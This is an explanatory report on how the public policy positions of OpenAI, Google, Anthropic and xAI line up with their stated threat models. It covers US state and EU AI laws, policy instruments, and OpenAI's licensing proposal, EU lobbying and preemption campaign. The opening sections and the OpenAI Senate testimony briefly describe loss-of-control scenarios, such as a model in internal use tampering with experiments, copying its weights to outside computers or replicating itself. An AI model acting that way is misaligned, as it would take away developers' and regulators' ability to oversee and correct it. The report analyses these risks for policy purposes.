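# Frontier AI companies' public policy positions and the threat models behind them

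## Threat models, policy instruments and how to compare them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Four of them, OpenAI, Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind), Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, have warned publicly since 2023 that AI could cause harm on a very large scale. They also lobby governments and say which laws they support and oppose. Their policy positions do not always match their warnings. A company may warn of one kind of disaster and ask for a law that would prevent another, or for no binding law at all.

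### From a feared scenario to a rule

A threat model describes who or what would cause a harm, by which steps, and at what point someone could stop it. The last part matters most for policy, because a rule helps only if it takes effect before the harmful step.

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to carry out. For example, a company may fear that a terrorist will sign up for its chatbot, get help he could not find elsewhere, and use it to make a pathogen in a laboratory. The terrorist gets access only once the model is released, so testing before release comes early enough for the company to act on the results. If testers find that the model gives real help with pathogens, the company can train it to refuse, filter the requests or hold the model back.

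Now suppose the company fears loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. Developers often use a new model inside the company before releasing it publicly, a practice called internal deployment. A model working on the company's own research code might pursue a goal that nobody gave it, tamper with experiments, and copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to computers outside the company. All of this could happen before launch, so a test in the week before launch would come too late, however good it was.

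METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) sets out this argument in full. METR, a non-profit that runs pre-deployment tests itself, still considers them probably necessary. But it argues that they address risks from outside users and do little about thieves who steal the weights, employees who secretly misuse a model, or a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can end the risk from public or staff use by stopping that use, but the weights remain on its servers and are still worth stealing. METR therefore recommends tests before widespread internal use, forecasts of the next model's capabilities, better security and monitoring, and protection for whistleblowers. An advocacy newsletter, Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, likewise tells policymakers that tests of public products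 miss the most significant risks.

### The laws and their status

Some of METR's recommendations are now law. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and it protects employees who report dangers. At the start of December 2026, the main laws and bills stood as follows.

- **California's SB 1047** (2024) would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models; the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it, after the four companies had taken differing positions.
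- **California's SB 53** requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after the veto, as The Hill and the California Governor's Office (2025) reported, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.
- **New York's RAISE Act** resembles SB 53 but demands more detailed plans and faster incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
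- **Illinois's SB 315** adds a yearly independent audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*; it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on safety plans and audits start a year later.
- **The EU AI Act** has bound developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European AI Office has had power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.
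- **The EU code of practice** explains how a developer can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed its chapter on safety and security.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, a federal bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, has not passed. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to committee on 23 July 2026, the day of its introduction.

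According to METR's comparison of frontier laws, updated in July 2026, the three signed state laws in this list all cover developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, though most duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The laws address the risk of events that kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons of mass destruction, crimes that an AI system commits autonomously, or loss of control. The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and the EU's code of practice adds harmful manipulation to these risks.

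### The instruments

Under **licensing**, a developer needs a government's permission before it may train or release a model. None of the laws above goes that far. Illinois forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file, but this is registration rather than licensing because the state does not first decide whether the model is safe. The FRONTIER Act contains an emergency power that places the burden of proof on the government, not on the developer as licensing does. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

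**Transparency rules** require a developer to publish safety plans, test results or incidents, but do not give anyone the power to block a release. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published plan risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and in New York the maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. However, because developers write their own plans, they can keep their commitments vague enough to be hard to violate. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by letting a federal official set minimum requirements.

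**Independent evaluation**, also called third-party testing, is testing or review of a model by a body that the developer does not control. The body may be private or part of government, like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the United States and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The usefulness of the testing depends heavily on access to the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testing before release still depended on companies' goodwill in July 2026, and quotes one person who blames this dependence for short testing windows and limited access. The EU code recommends at least twenty working days of access before a release.

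Audit laws and proposals also differ in what the outsider checks. Morrison Foerster describes Illinois as the first state to mandate independent safety audits, but according to METR's closer reading of the statute, the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its plan, not whether its models are safe. The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest companies by having a licensed verifier assess whether their precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. California moved in the same direction in September 2026 with SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

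**Incident reporting** rules require a developer to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three shorten the period to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that New York's 72 hours begin once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so it cannot always wait for its own investigation to finish. The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline. According to METR's summary of SB 53, a theft of weights is reportable in California only when it leads to death or injury. Under the EU code, the theft itself must be reported within five days. The EU rule is more useful for threat models that start with stolen weights, because it gives the authorities a warning while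 there is still time to act.

**Federal preemption** means that a US national law overrides state laws on the same subject. It can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further than Congress, or a floor, which lets stricter state laws survive. The FRONTIER Act began as a ceiling on new state duties in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline that turns it into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress has enacted neither version. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and the White House has since relied on an executive order and a legislative proposal.

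The case for one national rule is mostly about cost. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says that conflicting state requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses. That may be true of the many state AI laws that apply to ordinary companies, but it is a weak argument against SB 53 and similar laws, because most of their duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to one federal proposal's three-year ban on state laws, arguing that the technology changes too fast for states to wait that long.

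**Export controls** limit sales abroad of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, to keep a rival country short of the computing power needed for frontier training. They work only while the rival has no other access to the same chips. Chinese developers gained access by renting computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026. US policy has also shifted. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and a year later members of both parties in Congress were pushing for stricter limits.

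**International inspection** would have a body set up by several states check whether data centres or developers comply with limits those states have agreed on. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The difficulty is that rival governments must first agree on the limits and then let the inspectors in.

### Which instrument meets which scenario

Besides misuse and loss of control, there are three other scenarios. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of successive, more capable AI systems. The second is that a rival state, nearly always China in American debate, will lead in AI and use that lead for military or political power. The third is structural risk, which is harm that arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems with no single one at fault. Google DeepMind treats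 it as a separate category. The table assesses the policy instruments against all five scenarios. Its judgements are original to this report and assume that each rule works as written.

| Scenario | Instruments that would address it | Instruments that would do little |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a released model | Independent evaluation before release; a licence to release; incident reporting, which helps to prevent a repeat | Export controls, since a customer of an American company needs no chips |
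| Loss of control during internal use | Evaluation before internal use; reports on internal use; a licence to train; a power to suspend internal use | Evaluation or licensing that begins only at public release; export controls |
| Recursive self-improvement | Disclosure and audit of AI-run research; a licence to train; international inspection, because developers abroad could carry on alone | Reports that appear only with a release; yearly audits, if capabilities change within months |
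| A rival state leading | Export controls; international inspection, if the rival accepts it | Domestic licensing, transparency rules and incident reporting, which do not bind the rival's developers |
| Structural risk | Incident reporting, if one authority can compare reports from many companies; international inspection under shared limits | Evaluation or licensing of one model at a time |

Preemption is not in the table because it determines only which government makes the rule. Its effect on safety depends on the federal law that comes with it and the state laws it displaces. A strict national law could improve on SB 53, but a ban on state laws with no federal replacement would just remove it.

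The measures in the recursive self-improvement row hardly exist in law yet. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that Trahan's rework of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

The rows can also conflict. Licensing that slows American developers might lower the risk of losing control of a model but raise the risk that China gets ahead. A company that worries about both can oppose licensing without contradicting itself, provided it explains how it weighs the two risks.

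### Fit, cost and timing

Three questions serve to compare the cases. They are this reference's own device and have no standing as an established method.

Fit is whether the rule would reduce the risk that the company described. This depends on the steps of the scenario, as in the example of the terrorist and the escaping model. Cost is how much money, time, secrecy or freedom to act the company would lose under the rule, and how much its competitors would lose. Timing is what else had changed when the company changed its position. That could be a new test result or an accident, but also a new government, a funding round, or a bill that was going to pass anyway.

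If a company warns about loss of control and supports SB 53, it is backing a law that only partly addresses that threat, because the state receives reports on internal use but has no power under the law to stop it. Compliance adds little burden if the company already publishes a safety plan, and more for a rival that does not. Support would be stronger evidence of the company's convictions if it came while the bill's fate was undecided than if it came after the governor had signed.

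These questions cannot establish a company's motives. A position can serve safety and profit at once, so finding a commercial benefit does not show that it was the reason for the position. For example, chip controls may slow a rival state's military programme and also hold back the Chinese companies that compete with American ones. A strict licensing requirement may stop a dangerous model and also keep small competitors out. Such a barrier to entry can be a symptom of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates. A poor fit between a policy and the stated threat does not prove bad faith either, since a company may back a weak law because it thinks no stronger one can pass.

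Companies' private motives cannot be observed. Researchers can inspect letters to legislators, testimony, lobbying records and political spending, but they mostly cannot see what executives believe or what lobbyists say in private meetings. The most informative cases are therefore those in which a company supports a rule that would disadvantage it, or opposes one that its own warnings seem to require.

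## OpenAI's 2023 call for licensing and an agency like the IAEA

In May 2023 OpenAI asked for stricter regulation than any of the laws listed above now contains. On 16 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should license the most capable AI models. Six days later he and fellow co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). At the time, ChatGPT had been public for less than six months, and the senators were still asking what kind of law they might write.

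### The scenario

The three co-founders described their fears in a short OpenAI post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought that within ten years AI systems could conceivably exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They used "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They wrote of existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, and compared the technology with nuclear energy and synthetic biology.

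"Governance of superintelligence" calls the safety of a superintelligence an open research question, which suggests a fear of losing control. But it does not describe the sequence of events that would lead to catastrophe or the last point at which someone could step in, so by the definition used here it is a warning rather than a threat model.

Altman was more specific in the Senate, but only after some prompting. According to the hearing record that Justin Hendrix published as *Transcript* (2023), chairman Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman as having called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could do significant harm to the world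 in many different ways. Later in the hearing he said regulators should look for models that can copy themselves and escape onto outside computers (a loss-of-control threat), help someone create a new biological agent (a misuse threat), or manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour.

The post also explained why OpenAI was building the technology at all. OpenAI expected enormous benefits and thought that stopping development would be risky and difficult. It wrote that the cost of building a superintelligence was falling every year and the number of developers was rising quickly. It argued that stopping everyone would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Falling costs and more developers also make regulation harder, including the regulation OpenAI proposed in the rest of the post.

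### The three proposals

The first proposal was coordination among the leading developers. Major governments could set up a joint project for existing developers to join, or the developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. The proposal gave neither a rate nor a unit for measuring capability. A cap would also need much the same monitoring as a complete halt, since in both cases inspectors have to find out whether someone is secretly training a stronger model. Under a cap, however, developers could keep improving their products and would have less reason to cheat than under a halt. The idea of limiting the pace returned in the 2026 proposals to slow frontier development.

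The second was an **international authority** over any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a model is deployed, and set how securely its developer must keep it. OpenAI expected this to come in stages, in which companies could first adopt some of the requirements voluntarily and individual countries could then put them into law. The authority would focus on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI system may say, to each country.

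The third was **technical research** into making a superintelligence safe. The authority would depend on this research, because an inspector can test a system against a safety standard only if researchers know what the standard should contain. OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to make a superintelligence safe.

They also wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, but did not say where the threshold should lie. They thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that applying the same standards to weaker models would distract from the dangerous ones.

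### Altman's licensing agency

The proposal in the Senate was national and more concrete. As Quartz explained at the time, the agency to license large models in the United States was separate from the international body for superintelligence. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English, and Altman gave three:

- a new agency to license projects whose capabilities exceed a set level, with the power to revoke a licence
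- a set of safety standards, with specific tests for dangerous capabilities that a model must pass before deployment
- independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

These reforms address misuse well, but they address loss of control only if the licence also covers training and internal use. Altman's own example was a model that copies itself out of the company, which could happen before any pre-deployment test. His opening statement mentioned licensing for both "development and release", so he seems to have intended this wider coverage, but he did not say what a developer would have to prove before it starts training.

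Altman said he did not want licences for the models available at the time. When Senator Mazie Hirono observed that a rule on labelling AI-generated images needs no licensing scheme, he agreed and said that licensing was meant for AI as it approached AGI. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to control particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

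Blumenthal soon told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes that praise but judged the licensing plan not ready. The open points above, chiefly the threshold and the conditions for a licence, support that judgement.

### What the IAEA can and cannot do

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with it. Each state declares its nuclear material and facilities and keeps accounts of them. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site, take samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. States that have accepted an additional protocol give inspectors wider access, including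 to places not declared as nuclear sites. If the agency finds a breach, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which decides on any sanctions.

The IAEA does not license reactors, and it cannot forbid a state from building one or order a state to shut one down. Governments and their regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States, make those decisions. The IAEA writes safety standards for reactors, but states can generally choose whether to adopt them.

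So OpenAI named the IAEA as its model but proposed several powers that belonged to another nuclear body. Senators Lindsey Graham and Peter Welch also drew on nuclear regulation, comparing AI licences with permits for nuclear plants, and Altman called Welch's comparison a great analogy.

| Power | IAEA | International authority in OpenAI's post | US agency in Altman's testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
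| Inspect | Yes, under agreements with states | Yes, for any project above the threshold | Yes, with independent audits |
| Enforce safety standards | Generally no | Yes, by testing for compliance | Yes |
| Restrict use or release | No | Yes, including the level of security | Yes, through tests before deployment |
| Grant and withdraw licences | No | Not among the powers listed | Yes |
| Respond to a breach | Reports to the Security Council | Not specified | Can withdraw the licence |

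The gap in the last row is serious because an international authority, unlike a US agency, can't rely on courts and fines. If it orders a developer to hold back a model, the developer's government has to enforce the order, and a government can refuse. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The IAEA also has little power to inspect the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China. These states accept inspections only at civilian facilities they have offered for the purpose. An AI authority on the same terms would have the least access in the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence, so the authority OpenAI proposed would need to be much stronger than the IAEA.

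Graham raised the problem of China in the hearing. According to Hendrix, Altman replied that a world organisation might not be necessary, so long as some controls had global effect. He had told another senator, Dick Durbin, that the idea sounded naive but had a precedent in the IAEA, and that the United States could set standards for others because of its power over the chip supply. This approach would seek global controls through American leverage rather than every state's consent. It would work for countries that depend on American chips, but it would give China a strong reason to make its own.

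Time is a further difficulty. The IAEA was founded twelve years after the first use of nuclear weapons, and the treaty that made its inspections compulsory for most states came into force only in 1970. OpenAI's scenario allowed only ten years in total. Blumenthal, who doubted regulators for other reasons, named the IAEA among agencies that have had failures and warned that a new agency without enough money and scientific expertise would be no match for the companies' own scientists.

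### Computing power in place of uranium

Nuclear inspection works because bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce, hard to make and possible to measure. OpenAI chose computing power, or compute, as the equivalent for AI. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. OpenAI wrote that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making the authority practicable.

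This is a reasonable starting point because inspectors can count chips and meter electricity but cannot observe intelligence. The comparison weakens over time, however, for three reasons.

**Training gets cheaper.** If computing power costs less each year, more organisations can afford to cross a fixed threshold, and the authority has to monitor more of them. OpenAI gave the falling cost of building a superintelligence as a reason nobody could stop its development.

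As algorithms improve, developers can get the same capability from less compute. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A dangerous model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, well below a threshold of 10^26. The regulator could lower the threshold, but it would then also catch harmless models. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because the IAEA has for decades used the same figure, 8 kilograms of plutonium, as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb.

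A nuclear inspector can tell that something is wrong when there is less plutonium than the accounts show, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The thief doesn't need to train the model again, and running it takes far less compute than training it, so tracking large training runs would not reveal the copy. The authority OpenAI proposed would have had power over security, which offers some defence against theft, but only for weights that nobody has yet stolen or published.

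When Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman what the law should cover, Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest definition, though it might have to go up or down as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate.

Capability is a better measure of danger than compute, but a regulator can test it only once a model is at least partly trained. A licence to begin training must therefore be based on something known beforehand, such as planned compute or a forecast of the model's abilities. A regulator can use a compute threshold to determine which developers must notify it before training, and then use capability tests to decide whether they may continue, use the model internally or release it.

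### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

When Altman publicly called for regulation, OpenAI had already spent a year trying to soften a European law. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported on documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

The dispute was about the draft AI Act's "high-risk" category, which brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) explains that the Commission had planned since 2020 to judge a system's risk by its sector and intended use. This suits a tool for sorting job applications, but a general-purpose model like GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, has no single intended use. In 2022 the French government, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, proposed bringing such models into the Act.

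Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. The Commission's record states that they were worried about general-purpose systems counting as high-risk by default. In September OpenAI followed up with a seven-page white paper, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. In the paper OpenAI asked for four main changes:

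- **A conditional exemption.** A provider of a general-purpose model would escape the high-risk duties if it excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, periodically assessed possible misuse and took reasonable measures against it. The draft withdrew the exemption from providers with sufficient reason to expect misuse, and OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking.
- **No high-risk label for realistic content.** Members of the European Parliament had proposed to classify systems as high-risk if their text could falsely pass for human writing. OpenAI preferred to rely on the Act's separate rules on disclosure.
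- **Freedom to make safety updates.** A change that reduces risk should not require a new official assessment, unless it turned out to do harm.
- **Narrower categories in education and employment.** Drafting a job advertisement or an exam question for a person to review should not count as high-risk.

Some of these requests are sensible for safety. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw should be able to fix it the same day, and rules should not punish a company for studying misuse. The exemption is harder to defend, because OpenAI would have assessed its own misuse risks and chosen its own remedies with no outside check. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI was in effect asking for trust in self-regulation.

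The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 no longer treated general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and it dropped the proposal on realistic text. It put lighter duties on "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. OpenAI said it had supported this separate category. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights concluded that OpenAI had got what it asked for.

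How much OpenAI contributed to this is uncertain, because other powerful organizations also tried to shape the law. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and trade associations had published a joint paper on the French proposal, BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*. The US government took a similar line, warning that risk-management duties for all such providers would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). The debate also changed independently of lobbying when ChatGPT's popularity took EU legislators by surprise in 2023, after OpenAI had sent its white paper (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, 2024).

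### Did OpenAI contradict itself?

The two positions can be read as consistent. The white paper dealt with GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E, which nobody considered close to superintelligence, and the later post exempted models below a high threshold. Altman told Hirono the same about the models of 2023. The high-risk duties were also poorly suited to the post's scenario of a superintelligence escaping control, because the Commission had designed them to protect consumers and fundamental rights. OpenAI could therefore oppose them without giving up a safeguard against that scenario.

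But the wording of the white paper fits less well, because any general-purpose model, however powerful, could have qualified for the proposed exemption if its provider met the three conditions. OpenAI wrote that AI needs oversight from beyond the industry, but it did not suggest stricter rules for stronger models. A Commission source told Perrigo that at the June meeting OpenAI's staff did not say what good regulation would look like. If OpenAI had already been convinced that a threshold was needed, it could have proposed one in September 2022. The Act eventually got a special tier for the most powerful general-purpose models, with the compute threshold of 10^25 operations mentioned above.

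OpenAI may have changed its mind as its models improved. Its spokesperson pointed out to TIME that both the Act and the company's public statements on AI capabilities had changed since the white paper. Yet in May 2023, the month of the superintelligence post, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the remark. The record does not prove that OpenAI contradicted itself, but it shows the company resisting duties in a detailed draft law while supporting much heavier ones that no legislature had yet drafted.

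### Would licensing have protected OpenAI?

Some people immediately suspected that OpenAI wanted rules that suited itself. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That'll Totally Work* (2023) describes a familiar strategy in which technology executives have learned to promote the regulation they prefer rather than oppose all of it. At the hearing, Marcus warned of regulatory capture, with requirements so burdensome that only large companies could meet them. Senator Josh Hawley thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue the companies instead.

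When Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman said that America might slow down and let China move faster, and that smaller companies might face burdens that only a company like OpenAI could handle. "The regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google," he said. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, open-source developers and independent researchers.

This answers the charge for small developers with small models, but not for a new company that wants to compete at the frontier, which would need a licence before it had OpenAI's revenue or experience with safety tests. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that only a few companies could train frontier models anyway, because of the resources required. If so, a licence would add little to the existing barrier. However, the superintelligence post predicted that costs would keep falling, which would make the licence a larger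 part of what kept newcomers out. Altman also saw some safety benefit in having few companies at the frontier, since a regulator would have fewer to watch, though this would also favour the companies already there.

Altman did, however, agree with Graham that the agency should be able to take away a company's licence and so put it out of business. A firm seeking only protection from competitors would hardly choose a regulator with that power, unless it expected never to lose its licence. The threat was still remote, because licensing first needed an act of Congress and a new agency. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March and, according to Altman, was not yet training a successor. He rejected a more immediate restriction, the six-month pause on stronger models that Marcus, Elon Musk and thousands of others had called for in an open letter.

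The scenario therefore explains the proposal's main features better than commercial interest alone does: a high threshold, powers over development as well as release, and international reach. But OpenAI risked little by supporting the proposal in 2023, because no licensing law was close to passing. When Altman next testified in Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down, according to Fortune (2025). By then, OpenAI had begun to oppose state AI laws.

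## OpenAI's campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI was already resisting state AI laws under President Biden, when it opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024. In its letter to the bill's author, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the company said it supported federal regulation that addresses the risks and keeps the United States in the lead. At the time, that could still have meant the licensing agency Altman had proposed a year earlier. In 2025 OpenAI asked for a voluntary federal scheme that would exempt participating companies from state rules on frontier models.

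### The submission to the White House

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan. The White House then invited proposals from the public. OpenAI sent its proposals on 13 March, signed by its vice president of global affairs (Lehane, 2025). They covered preemption, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's use of AI.

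OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership overseen by the Department of Commerce, perhaps through a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. Participating companies would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities, and could test models on secure federal premises. In return, they would get classified intelligence on threats, an easier path to federal contracts, and protection from liability and from state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI cited the vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such a rule.

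OpenAI justified its request for preemption by citing 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures that year. That figure included AI bills of every kind, but the specific relief OpenAI proposed concerned only frontier model security. The same proposal also included a broader guarantee that no state law would undermine America's lead in AI, which could cover almost anything. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress, but it did not say what binding national duties, if any, the act should contain.

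OpenAI wanted the government to defend the view that fair use, a doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted works without the owner's consent, covers training AI models. It asked officials to monitor the lawsuits then under way and weigh in where necessary. OpenAI was a defendant in several of them, including one from The New York Times. It also asked the government to stop other countries from imposing stricter rules on American companies. OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would use the copyrighted material anyway, so without fair use "the race for AI is effectively over".

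In its infrastructure proposals, OpenAI supported government loans, tax credits and guaranteed purchases of computing power. It also wanted a national programme to build power lines, which it said could take ten years or more under existing procedures, and it proposed zones where data centres and power plants could skip some environmental reviews. Two months before making these proposals, it had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres with partners including Oracle and SoftBank.

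On exports, OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers of countries in a Biden-era rule on the spread of AI chips, but move more countries into the top tier and remove the caps on how much computing power they could buy. China and its close partners would stay in the bottom tier, under controls that could become stricter. OpenAI wanted as much of the world as possible to build on American technology, and described the "total addressable market" as every country except China and its few allies.

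Finally, OpenAI asked federal agencies to buy AI faster. It said security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector, and proposed a faster process.

### China in place of superintelligence

All five proposals relied on the same scenario, in which China overtakes the United States and authoritarian governments shape how the world uses AI. OpenAI explained the early steps in some detail. In its account, China's Communist Party wants to lead in AI by 2030 and can direct energy, money and engineers towards that goal. American developers lose time to state laws and training data to copyright claims, while Chinese developers ignore both. China then spreads cheap models abroad, partly by pressuring countries that depend on its infrastructure loans. Those countries come to rely on the models, and Beijing could order a developer to alter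 them or use them to collect the countries' data.

This is closer to a threat model than the 2023 post on superintelligence was, because it shows where a government could step in. But OpenAI warned that autocratic powers would take away people's freedoms without describing how a Chinese lead in AI would bring that about in the United States.

The weakest step in OpenAI's argument is the one about state laws. OpenAI argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That is true, but Congress would have the same problem with a company in China. If the objection is sound, it applies to any demanding American law, so it is no particular reason to prefer a federal one.

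In his written testimony to the Senate that May (*Testimony of Sam Altman*, 2025), Altman took the same position, calling for an American-led AI built on democratic values to prevail over an authoritarian one. He wrote that AGI would bring "new risk areas" and had to be safe, but he did not name any of the risks.

After a revision in April 2025, however, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for testing models and choosing safeguards, still covered most of the dangers discussed in 2023. In written answers after the hearing, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Altman told senators that OpenAI evaluated its models under this framework. The table compares the three.

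| Danger | OpenAI in May 2023 | Submission, written testimony and letter to Newsom, 2025 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | One of Altman's examples | A brief mention among national security risks | Tracked, with safeguards required above a threshold |
| A model that copies itself and escapes | One of Altman's examples | Absent | Under research, without a fixed threshold |
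| Manipulation of people's beliefs | One of Altman's examples | Only as a danger from foreign models | No longer tracked |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | Main subject of the post | Absent | Partly covered, through tracking of AI self-improvement |
| China taking the lead | A possible cost of regulation | Main subject | Not a category |

Misuse appeared in both the framework and the policy documents, though the policy documents barely mentioned it. Loss of control appeared in the framework but not among the dangers OpenAI asked the government to prevent. The White House had asked about American competitiveness, so OpenAI's submission naturally concentrated on China. But OpenAI also proposed removing state rules on frontier model security, and those rules addressed the dangers it had left out.

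The framework could not replace such rules, because OpenAI could rewrite it at will. The April version allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that included a public statement. Competition can therefore weaken a voluntary plan, and a law that binds every developer would help prevent this.

### Altman's second appearance in the Senate

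On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow the EU and create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Tech Brew (2025) contrasted this answer with Altman's endorsement of licensing two years earlier, and noted that another party was now in power.

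The question was loaded, because the EU AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get a regulator's approval before release. Altman might have answered differently about a narrow licence for the few most capable systems, but he did not make that distinction, even though he had proposed such a licence in 2023.

Altman argued that AI depends on computing power, algorithms and data, and that rules restricting any of these would drive users to foreign products. This argument applies more to copyright and construction rules than to safety tests. His answer when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe was more relevant to safety tests. He said that OpenAI's new models and features often reached the EU late because of a long process before release, and that a country could not compete if it was always some months behind.

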